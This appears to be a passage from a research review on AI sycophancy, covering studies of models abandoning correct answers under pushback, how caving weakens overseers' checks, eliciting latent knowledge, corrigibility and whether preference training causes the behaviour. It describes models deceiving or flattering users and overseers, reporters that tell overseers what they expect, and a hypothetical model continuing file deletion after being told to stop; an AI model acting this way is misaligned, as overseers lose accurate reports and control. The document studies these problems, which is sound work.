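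Atwell and colleagues then trained the small Llama model on its own most consistent estimates. The user's extra influence fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but a third party's influence rose from about zero to 0.66. The model treated the user more like anyone else, which is an improvement, but it did not become reliably harder to sway. Its total shift fell from 1.16 to 0.78 in single estimates but rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the researchers sampled each estimate five times.

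### Whether resisting pushback makes a model stubborn

A model trained to resist pushback may also refuse to be corrected when it is wrong. This objection has some support, because giving in to a user and usefully updating an answer appear to share machinery. Testing it requires counting how many wrong answers the model corrects after pushback, as well as how many right answers it abandons.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, challenged ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions and reported sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases. But the models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.66%. The cave rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, is higher than 14.66% because that figure is a share of all cases. If half of the first answers had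 been correct, for example, the cave rate would have been about 29%.

In the test by Fanous and colleagues, many of the changes from a wrong answer to the right one may have been warranted, because the rebuttal supplied the right answer. *FIGS* (2026), a newer test of sycophancy, describes the four rebuttals they used: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation, each added to the ones before. In mathematics, changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by about nine to one, but in medicine the two were nearly equal. *FIGS* argues that the overall rate wrongly treats accepting a valid correction as the same fault as yielding to pressure. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the right-to-wrong changes from the same test, but their measure therefore can't detect when a model refuses a valid correction.

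Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counts both directions and gives a formula for their combined effect. Let a be the model's accuracy before the objection, c its correction rate and k its cave rate. The change in accuracy is

gain = (1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first answered 66.0% of exam questions correctly. After "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 questions, that is about 147 answers corrected and 90 lost, so accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points (0.340 × 0.432 − 0.660 × 0.136).

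Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even accuracy, c/(c + k), which is about 76% for this model. Pushback helps on balance below that level and does harm above it. For pushback to help a more accurate model, the model has to cave much less often than it accepts corrections. At 95% accuracy, the correction rate would have to be more than 19 times the cave rate.

The result depended heavily on how much the model could write before its final answer. Lee limited replies to a fixed number of tokens (words or fragments of words). The table gives the results for the main comparisons on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and ARC, a collection of school science questions.

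| Model and questions | Token limit | First accuracy | Cave rate | Correction rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
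| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

When replies could be longer, the model corrected many more of its wrong answers after pushback, while the effect on how often it abandoned right answers was much smaller. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make pushback look harmful when it would have helped. With short replies, an internal signal that predicted which wrong answers the model would correct also predicted which right answers it would abandon. With full replies, the signal no longer helped predict which right answers it would abandon. Lee concludes that resisting pushback and accepting correction conflict partly because researchers test models that cannot finish reasoning.

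But the experiment doesn't show that the objection caused the gain. Lee took the first answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the four option letters, before it had written any reasoning. The second answer came after a reply of up to 1,024 tokens. A neutral request to think the question through might have improved the answers just as much. Lee reports no control with a neutral second message and the same room to reason, which would settle this.

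Either way, the result suggests that checking the answer is a sensible response to bare doubt, even though the objection may provide very little evidence about Jupiter. If the assistant finds an error, it has a new reason to change its answer. If it finds none, it should keep the answer. The models did not always do this, and even with full replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

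Lee also tried to reduce caving without reducing correction, by shifting Qwen3-4B's activations in the direction typical of cases where it had kept a right answer. A strong shift cut the cave rate from 6.1% to zero, but the correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. The shift made the model less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong, and left its accuracy unchanged.

Lee then applied the adjustment only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in the larger Qwen3-8B. A perfect classifier would have raised it by 6.9 and 1.5 points. The smaller model missed most of the possible benefit because its correct answers could not be identified reliably enough, a problem for any rule about keeping correct answers. Lee tested these adjustments mainly on models answering without reasoning,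 the condition in which caving and correction are most closely linked. The adjustments might work better on full replies.

Training has had more success than adjusting activations. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of every reply that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. Some models saw only examples in which they should resist persuasion, some saw only examples in which they should accept it, and some saw an equal mixture.

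In the test dialogues, the other speaker was right half the time and wrong half the time. The table shows how often the two Llama 3.1 models ended with the right answer.

| Training | 8B, should resist | 8B, should accept | 70B, should resist | 70B, should accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
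| Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training models only to resist persuasion made them stubborn, as the objection predicts. Training them both to resist and to accept persuasion avoided this, and made them better at resisting than resist-only training did. In a separate "Are you sure?" test, the 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% without further training, but stayed at about 73% after training on both. The resist-only model's accuracy also barely changed when challenged, but it was only about 44% to begin with, because in some training runs the model had learned to refuse to answer. Reporting only the change in accuracy would have made this model look successful.

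Stengel-Eskin and colleagues looked for what made the 8B model switch answers after the balanced training. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice about 96% of the time. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Comparing the two probabilities is close to applying Bayes' rule, but it leaves out how reliable the speaker is. It also depends on the model's probabilities being accurate, and they may be much less accurate on unfamiliar subjects than on trivia.

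The test dialogues came from the same procedure as the training examples, so the results may overstate how well the method works. But some of the benefit carried over to other sets of questions, where models trained on trivia were also harder to mislead. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) similarly claims that its training improves factual robustness on scientific questions "without sacrificing adaptability". These results show that a model can learn to resist bad corrections without losing the ability to accept good ones, though a large commercial assistant might not achieve the same balance.

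Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that resistance to persuasion could also make models harder to control. The risk is smaller if developers distinguish what an assistant believes from what it does. For example, a user writing a quiz may insist on Saturn as an answer. The assistant can say it still thinks the answer is Jupiter, then print Saturn as he asked.

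## What overseers can learn from a model that gives way

An assistant that gives way only repeats the user's opinion. According to the fourth premise, this matters most when the user's job is to judge the model's work, because that requires a report that does not depend on what the user already thinks.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a reviewer answers 100 yes-or-no questions and then asks a model the same questions. He is right 80% of the time and the model 90%, and their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong on the questions he gets wrong than on the others. Both are right on 72 questions (0.8 × 0.9 × 100) and both are wrong on 2. Since there are only two possible answers, they agree on these 74, and the reviewer is right on 72 of them, or about 97%. They disagree on the other 26, and the model is right on 18.

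If the model adopts the reviewer's view in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, they agree on 13 more questions, but the reviewer is right on only 4 of those. He is then right on 76 of the 87 questions on which they agree, or about 87%. If the model always adopts his view, they agree on everything and he is right 80% of the time, the same as before he asked.

In general, if the reviewer is right with probability r, the model with probability m, and the model gives way in a share c of disagreements, then

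P(reviewer right | agreement) = [rm + c·r(1 − m)] / [rm + (1 − r)(1 − m) + c(r(1 − m) + (1 − r)m)]

| Disagreements in which the model gives way | Agreements per 100 questions | Reviewer right when they agree | Reviewer's 20 errors that the model disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 97% | 18 |
| Half | 87 | 87% | 9 |
| All | 100 | 80% | 0 |

The remaining disagreements are as informative as before, because the model is still right in about 69% of them. But more of the agreed answers are wrong, and the reviewer has least reason to recheck those. If he believes the model never gives way, he expects about one error in every 37 agreed answers, but when it gives way half the time, the true figure is about one in eight.

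Giving way does no harm when the model was wrong. A model that gave way only in those cases would agree with the reviewer on 82 of the 100 questions, and he would be right on 80 of those. He would be wrong on all 18 questions where they still disagreed. A model that gave way only when it had been right would agree with him on 92 questions, and he would be right on 72 of those. Its agreement should then make him slightly less confident in an answer, since he is right on 78% of the questions where they agree and 80% overall. An overseer therefore needs to know both how often the model gives up right answers (the cave rate) and how often it gives up wrong ones (the correction rate).

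The reviewer's simplest remedy is to ask the model before revealing his own answers. In this example, that restores the full 97%. It is harder when the material already contains his opinion, as when a programmer asks for a check of code he wrote. The reviewer also has 26 disagreements to settle, and he can't discuss them with the model without revealing what he thinks.

Hiding the overseer's opinion from the model doesn't help either if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If they were both wrong on 6 questions instead of 2, with the same individual accuracy, and the model never gave way, the answers they agreed on would be right about 93% of the time. A model could come to share people's mistakes without hearing anyone's opinion, by learning how people judge.

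### Reporting what a person would conclude

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get honest reports from a system that has information its overseers lack. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people.

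Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others only make it look safe because someone has replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera. To forecast the picture correctly in such a case, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way. The overseers see only the picture, so they would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, which answers such questions using the predictor's internal state. People can train it only on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond in that representation and reports its location. A "human simulator" uses only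 the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person would conclude from them.

The human simulator and the translator give different answers only when the evidence would fool a person. If the training cases include no such evidence, both reporters earn the same score, and Christiano and colleagues do not think it obvious which one training would produce. If the people who label the cases sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because only the simulator copies their mistakes.

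More cameras would help, but the overseers would then have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* cover 197 attempts at a better solution, which the center judged by looking for counterexamples. A human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or the camera has been hacked, so one idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. But a reporter could earn that reward without being more honest, by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the picture.

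These counterexamples show what could go wrong in the worst case. The Center was looking for a method that would work however the predictor reasoned, so a proposal's failure doesn't mean that ordinary training would produce the bad reporter.

### The 2026 impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) put the problem in mathematical form in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, some of which the developers can't observe. An agent answers questions about the variables, and its answer is honest if it names the value the agent considers most probable. An evaluator, who need not be the developer, gives a reward of 1 when the answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. The paper calls an agent "robustly capable" if it earns as much reward as possible however conditions change.

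Their first result is that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information to work out the truth, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, as long as the evaluator recognises them.

The next result is that every robustly capable agent is dishonest if its evaluator makes "learnable" mistakes, meaning that the agent's best guess about the truth sometimes differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. This follows because the reward depends on matching the evaluator, so when the two guesses differ, the agent gets the most reward by giving the answer it expects the evaluator to give. Mistakes that the agent can't predict need not have this effect. But if a rater tells the assistant that he believes the answer is Saturn, and then marks its reply by that belief, the assistant can easily predict his mistake.

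Friedl and colleagues then suppose that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. An agent that aims to say what is true and an agent that aims to say what the evaluator believes would both earn full reward on every training case. But they would give different answers in any situation outside the training cases where the evaluator would be wrong. A training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may produce either one.

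One example is an agent trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, the agent may have learned to predict what the engineer would say rather than whether the code is correct. The difference would appear only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

The proofs assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that the agent can't be mistaken about what it observes, and that each question asks for the value of one variable. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator understands correctly how the world works, which they admit is too optimistic. Honesty would probably be harder to secure without the first and last assumptions.

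The most important assumption is indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the honest agent might be simpler to learn. The result also covers only training that depends on behaviour, and developers could use feedback from the agent's internal activations as well. The theorem shows that behaviour-based training cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not give the probability of a dishonest agent, so the word "impossibility" in the title is too strong.

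*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, including each evaluator's quality in the model's input, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model would still have to extrapolate to an evaluator better than any it had in training. Friedl and colleagues' result gives no assurance that it would extrapolate honestly if it got feedback only on its answers.

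### How closely caving fits

A chat assistant that says whatever the user believes is a kind of human simulator. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a questioner asks such a model whether it is now completely honest, and it answers yes because it calculates that this is what he is most likely to believe.

An assistant that first said Jupiter may not have been reporting its own view. Before the user has expressed an opinion, Jupiter may be the best guess about what he would accept, since he could find that answer in any reference book. After he objects, the best guess changes.

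But the planet question lacks the main difficulty of the diamond example, because people can look up the answer. Developers can include training cases in which the user is wrong, so that an assistant loses reward by agreeing. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did roughly this in their balanced training. An assistant could still earn reward in such cases by predicting what the writer of the answer key would say rather than by telling the truth, so a model that learned never to cave might still fail on questions that nobody can check. But if developers can't prevent caving even where they have the answers, they seem less likely to solve that harder problem.

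The problem of eliciting latent knowledge also arises only if the system still has the knowledge. On the change-of-mind account, the model no longer has it and has adopted the overseer's opinion, so he would learn nothing about the planets even from an honest report. The fourth premise therefore holds even if the model is not being dishonest.

Caving is also easier to notice than the error of a human simulator, which would have predicted the user's view and said Saturn from the start. When a model caves, its correct answer is still in the conversation. A reviewer who sees the answer change after an objection that gives no reasons could discard the second answer and keep the first. That only helps if he recognises that the model gave in, and he may well take the change as confirmation that he was right.

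### What people do with agreement

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically how a person who reasons perfectly well could make that mistake. She sees some initial data d₀, forms a hypothesis h* and tells it to a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with data from the world, and over time her beliefs would approach the truth. A sycophantic one picks data d₁ that fit her hypothesis, with probability p(d₁|h*). She doesn't know this, so she updates by Bayes' rule as if the data were independent:

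p(h|d₀, d₁) = p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) / Σ p(d₁|h′) p(h′|d₀)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses h′. It equals the chance that the chatbot produces d₁, averaged over the hypotheses people might bring. The two cancel, so the average belief in h stays at p(h|d₀) after the reply. If 20 people in 100 began with the right hypothesis, about 20 would still favour it after many such replies, but each person would have become more certain of the hypothesis they started with.

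The researchers tested this with 557 people and a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received a new sequence. If someone guessed "increases by two", the chatbot might show 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule. The researchers varied how the chatbot, based on GPT-5.1, chose its sequences.

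| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had about the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Its effect differed greatly from that of random sequences, but that comparison was exploratory, and more people in the random group left before giving a final rating. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance.

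The mathematical argument applies more directly to caving than this experiment, which did not test it because nobody disputed an answer and the sequences were all genuine examples of the rule. When a model caves to a reviewer, his own view has produced its reply. If he counts that reply as independent evidence, he becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. If he knows that the model always gives way, he can ignore its agreement, but then he gains nothing by asking.

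People can trust a model more when it always agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues found this in conversations about personal conflicts, in a study published in *Science* in 2026. According to Batista and Griffiths, who summarise an earlier version, people trusted the sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. This is only indirect evidence about overseers, because the study concerned social sycophancy, which is approval of a person's conduct. Someone checking contracts or code has less at stake personally and may be more alert.

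Overseers might also catch the errors by checking for themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well people do this when they already have an answer in front of them. Their work is part of research on scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker systems can reliably check stronger ones.

In the larger of two experiments, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The answers they saw were right 75% of the time. Their own final answers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, so the research left them no more accurate than if they had accepted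 every answer from the model.

Participants' research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The same thing happened in a second wave of participants, even though they earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any part of the model's explanation as support for its conclusion. A group of ten who worked without AI also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than everyone in the main experiment, but the group is too small to show that working alone is better.

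The model in that experiment never gave way, so its effect on people both supports the fourth premise and poses a problem for it. An independent report is useful only if the overseer's own judgment is also independent. In the example of the 100 questions, an answer that the reviewer and the model agree on is 97% likely to be correct because each formed a view before hearing the other's. That independence is lost if the reviewer copies the model, which can happen even when the model keeps to its own answer.

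The smaller experiment shows one way people overcome a model's errors. In it, 192 participants each questioned an older model about four problems, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which the participant was right although the model's initial guess was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions, or both.

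That technique would be less useful with a model that gives way to any objection, because the model would contradict itself on questions it got right as well as those it got wrong. A contradiction would then no longer point to an error. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers also did better when its guess was wrong, but they did no better overall. Asking for both sides lets overseers see the case against their own view without having to dispute anything.

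Recchia and colleagues warn that their results cover only simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Both experiments used models that are now well out of date.

### Whether caving to users predicts caving to overseers

Most tests of whether a model gives way involve a user asking a quiz question. An overseer might be a safety researcher, a professional reviewer or another program, and a model could treat any of these differently from that user. Some overseers, such as a monitoring program that reads finished conversations, never give the model an opinion to adopt, so giving way in chat is weak evidence of how informative the model's work will be to them.

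The distinction between users and evaluators is less sharp when people work with a model directly. A programmer who asks an assistant to explain its changes to his code is a user, but he also decides whether to accept them. In Friedl and colleagues' proof, the evaluator can be anyone whose judgment determines the reward, so users are evaluators if a developer trains on their ratings.

In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, a source's apparent credibility influenced commercial models more than who would see their answer. If that pattern holds, a model would be more likely to adopt a mistaken view from an expert overseer than from a random user. The model's agreement would then be weaker evidence that the expert is right, because the model would be relying more on the expert's opinion.

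This is still an inference from multiple-choice questions. A direct test would give a model the same task twice, with the same mistaken objection coming once from an ordinary user and once from someone its instructions identify as the reviewer of its work. The most important cases would be objections to the model's account of what it had done, because an overseer often has no answer key to check that account against.

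### Disagreeing and still obeying

One objection is that a model trained to keep its answer when someone disagrees may be harder to control. This matters most when the person correcting it is an overseer. Researchers call the willingness to be corrected or shut down "corrigibility". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain in *Corrigibility* that a system pursuing a goal usually has a reason to resist being switched off or given a different goal, since either would stop it from achieving its current one.

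The objection conflates two kinds of resistance, disagreeing with an overseer's claim and refusing an overseer's instruction. Suppose an engineer sees a model deleting files and tells it to stop, saying they are customer records. The model has checked the files and believes they are temporary copies.

| What the model says | What it does | What the engineer has |
|---|---|---|
| "I still think these are temporary copies, but I've stopped." | Stops | Control and the model's assessment |
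| "You're right, these were customer records." | Stops | Control and a false account |
| "I still think these are temporary copies." | Continues | The model's assessment but no control |
| "You're right, I've stopped." | Continues | Neither |

The first reply lets the engineer check the files while the deletion is stopped, then decide whether to let the work continue. The second reply, caving, looks cooperative and also stops the deletion, but he may then spend a day restoring records that were never lost, or retrain the model to avoid a mistake it did not make. Soares and colleagues also require that a corrigible system not deceive or manipulate its programmers. A model that says "you're right" while believing otherwise fails that requirement, even though it obeyed.

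Disagreement is harder to keep separate from refusal when the instruction is about what to say. An overseer may tell a model to give Saturn as the answer in a report for other people, even though the model thinks it's wrong. If the model does so without comment, readers will assume Saturn is the model's own finding. It could follow the instruction and note in the report that the overseer supplied the answer. But if the overseer forbids the note, the model can't both obey him and be honest with readers, and separating disagreement from refusal doesn't settle whether obedience or honesty should come first.

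A model that argues at length against every shutdown might talk its overseers out of a shutdown they need, without ever disobeying. A reasonable limit would be for the model to state its disagreement and reasons once, comply, and answer any further questions. In an emergency, it should stop first and explain afterwards.

Rewarding a model for standing by its answers might also make it more likely to stand by its plans, and it is less clear that training can separate the two. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models only to resist persuasion, the models became stubborn, which makes this side effect plausible, although the experiment concerned answers and not instructions. Developers could include training cases in which the model earns full reward only if it both states its disagreement and does as the overseer asks. They would then have to test compliance separately, because a model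 that rarely abandons correct answers under pressure may or may not stop when told to.

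## Whether training for approval causes the behaviour

The fifth premise is that the model caves because of its training, not because it lacks knowledge. On this view, people preferred agreeable replies, and training rewarded the model for producing them.

Training for approval can explain the behaviour only if raters sometimes prefer agreement to truth, the preference model learns this from their choices, and further training then makes the assistant agree more often. There is fairly good evidence that raters and preference models sometimes favour agreement. Recent studies differ on how much training on these judgments contributes to finished assistants giving up correct answers when users disagree.

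### What raters and preference models favour

Sharma and colleagues examined data that Anthropic had collected by showing people two replies and asking which was more helpful. They used GPT-4 to compare the replies in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and closeness to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It predicted the choice correctly in 71.3% of the pairs not used to fit it, roughly as accurate as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

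Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs, and such a match was consistently among the best predictors of their choice. But the effect was small, since no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness and many other qualities also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

The researchers also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", 95% of the time. This could be largely because the model scores detailed replies above curt ones. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. The competing replies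 were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts.

Crowd-workers also chose the truthful reply less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. They were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, without internet access, so they may simply have failed to recognise the error.

Favouring replies that the preference model scored highly had mixed effects. As reinforcement learning on Claude 2 progressed, the model increasingly slanted its feedback towards the user's tastes and repeated the user's mistakes. When the researchers instead kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, it repeated mistakes and agreed with wrong answers less often. Neither experiment tracked whether the model changed its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the researchers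 concluded that earlier stages of training probably contribute to it.

### When optimisation makes agreement more common

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out exactly when this kind of training increases agreement. Let x be a conversation in which the user has a false belief, and y a possible reply. A(x,y) is 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and r(x,y) is its reward. Ideal preference training changes the model's original probabilities π₀ to

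π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(βr(x,y)) / Z

Here β sets how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The chance that the model endorses the false belief then changes by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is over the replies the original model would give. In words, agreement becomes more common if, among those replies, the ones that agree tend to have higher values of e^(βr). Since A is either 0 or 1, the same change can be written as

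p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original chance of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) for replies that agree and replies that don't.

Suppose an assistant originally accepts a user's claim about Saturn 20% of the time, and m₁ is 1.5 while m₀ is 1. Then Z is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.1, and agreement rises by about 7 points to 27%. If the assistant had agreed only 1% of the time, the same rewards would raise this to just 1.5%. Moderate training of this kind strengthens an existing tendency to agree but has little effect on a model that almost never agrees.

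When β is small, meaning that training optimizes only weakly for reward, agreement increases if replies that agree with the user have a higher average reward than those that don't. When β is large, agreement can increase even if agreeing replies have a lower average reward, provided a few of them have very high rewards.

The paper traces the reward back to the raters' choices. It takes the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correcting one in each pairing, then averages them over all pairings. If the preference model can represent the raters' choices exactly, agreement has the higher average reward whenever the average log-odds are positive. They can be negative even when most of the raters' choices favour agreement. If raters chose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds would be about −0.09.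 The strong rejection in the tenth pairing would outweigh the mild preferences in the other nine, so training would initially favour correction.

To see how often real preference models favour agreement, the researchers took a set of questions on which the user was mistaken and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Correction had the higher average score on most questions, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of them, and slightly more often when the user asked "Are you sure?"

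The researchers next sampled several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest reward score. Sampling more replies made the chosen one more sycophantic when the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic when it favoured correction. This supports the predicted direction of the effect, but the theorem assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, so it cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect in a real assistant.

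The researchers also conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate replies to their own messages, because they may believe the misconceptions they wrote. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect such ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

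User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. Users in a small trial liked it, and it did well on the standard tests. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response.

The episode fits the reward explanation, but OpenAI called its account an early assessment and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. It did not publish a comparison that changed only the ratings, or report how often the model abandoned correct answers. It said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A model could do all of that and still keep a correct answer when a user disagrees, so the episode is much better evidence about social sycophancy than about caving.

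### The same models at successive stages

A more direct test is to measure caving before and after preference training. Yang and colleagues did this for three families of open models whose developers had released the model from each training stage. They asked mathematical and medical questions, then disputed the answers with the four rebuttals from *SycEval*, which range from a plain contradiction to an invented citation. The table shows how often each model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Instruction tuning is the stage in which the model learns from example replies.

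| Model | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training reduced caving in two families and raised it by only 3.3 points in the third. If training for approval were the main cause, we would expect a large rise at that stage.

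The high rates after pre-training are harder to interpret. A model at this stage, usually called a base model, has learned only to continue text and often writes something other than an answer. Yang and colleagues filtered out many malformed replies and had another language model judge the rest, but when a base model changes its answer, it may still be closer to rambling than deferring. SmolLM3 also had an intermediate round of training, after which its rate was only 24.5%. Instruction tuning then more than doubled that rate, an increase the table does not show.

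The pattern was clearer for social sycophancy, which rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after instruction tuning. Preference training then changed it by at most four points. On questions of opinion, preference training had a larger effect in one model family, Tülu 3, where it added 7.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern in the models' activations that accompanied agreement with a user's opinions, and measured how strongly the training examples produced it. Instruction and preference examples produced it about equally strongly, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. Within the preference data, the preferred replies produced it more strongly than the rejected ones in all three model families, as the reward explanation predicts. The researchers derived the pattern from questions of opinion, so it may be weak evidence about models giving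 up correct answers to factual questions.

Training for approval might also have had an indirect effect through the instruction examples. Commercial assistants that had already had preference training wrote many of them. A new model that learned to agree by imitating these examples would show the behaviour before anyone had rewarded it for agreeing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, because the commercial developers do not publish their training data.

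### Influence and firmness

Yao and colleagues found a different pattern in 13 models from five lineages, mostly because they measured something else. They argue that the rate at which a model changes its answers mixes how much a claim influences the model with how firmly the model held its answer. They measure firmness as the lead of the model's own answer a over the suggested answer s, before anyone makes a suggestion:

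gap₀ = log p(a) − log p(s)

The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead:

push = gap₀ − gap after the suggestion

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as gap₀. Suppose one model gives Jupiter 80% and Saturn 10%, a gap of about 2.1, and another gives them 98% and 1%, a gap of about 4.6. If a user's claim pushes both models towards Saturn by 3, the first switches and the second does not, although the claim influenced them equally.

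Later training increased the models' typical lead by a factor of about 2 to 20 but changed accuracy little on most of the question sets. Because of this larger lead, the later models switched less often than their base models when the claim was part of the original question, even though the claim influenced them no less. The base models already gave more weight to some sources than to others, in nearly the same order as the later models. Yao and colleagues conclude that this kind of deference begins in pre-training.

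Caving to an objection followed a different pattern, and was less common in the base models than in the finished assistants. The researchers let each model answer, then replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted the correct answers into five groups by firmness. The three base models they could measure gave up at most 20% of answers in almost every group, and close to none in the firmest. The finished assistants gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

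Caving to user disagreement was already present after instruction tuning, before preference training. In the Tülu 3 lineage, it was highest at that stage and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Caving can therefore arise without preference training, which can either increase or reduce it.

In another test, the user said "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option. The later models adopted the wrong option on 12 to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer when this sentence came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when it came after they had answered. OLMo 2 gave up all its firmest answers at every later stage, while the finished Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter. The sentence contains the same information in both positions, so the models seem to have learned a response to being contradicted that goes beyond treating the user's claim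 as evidence.

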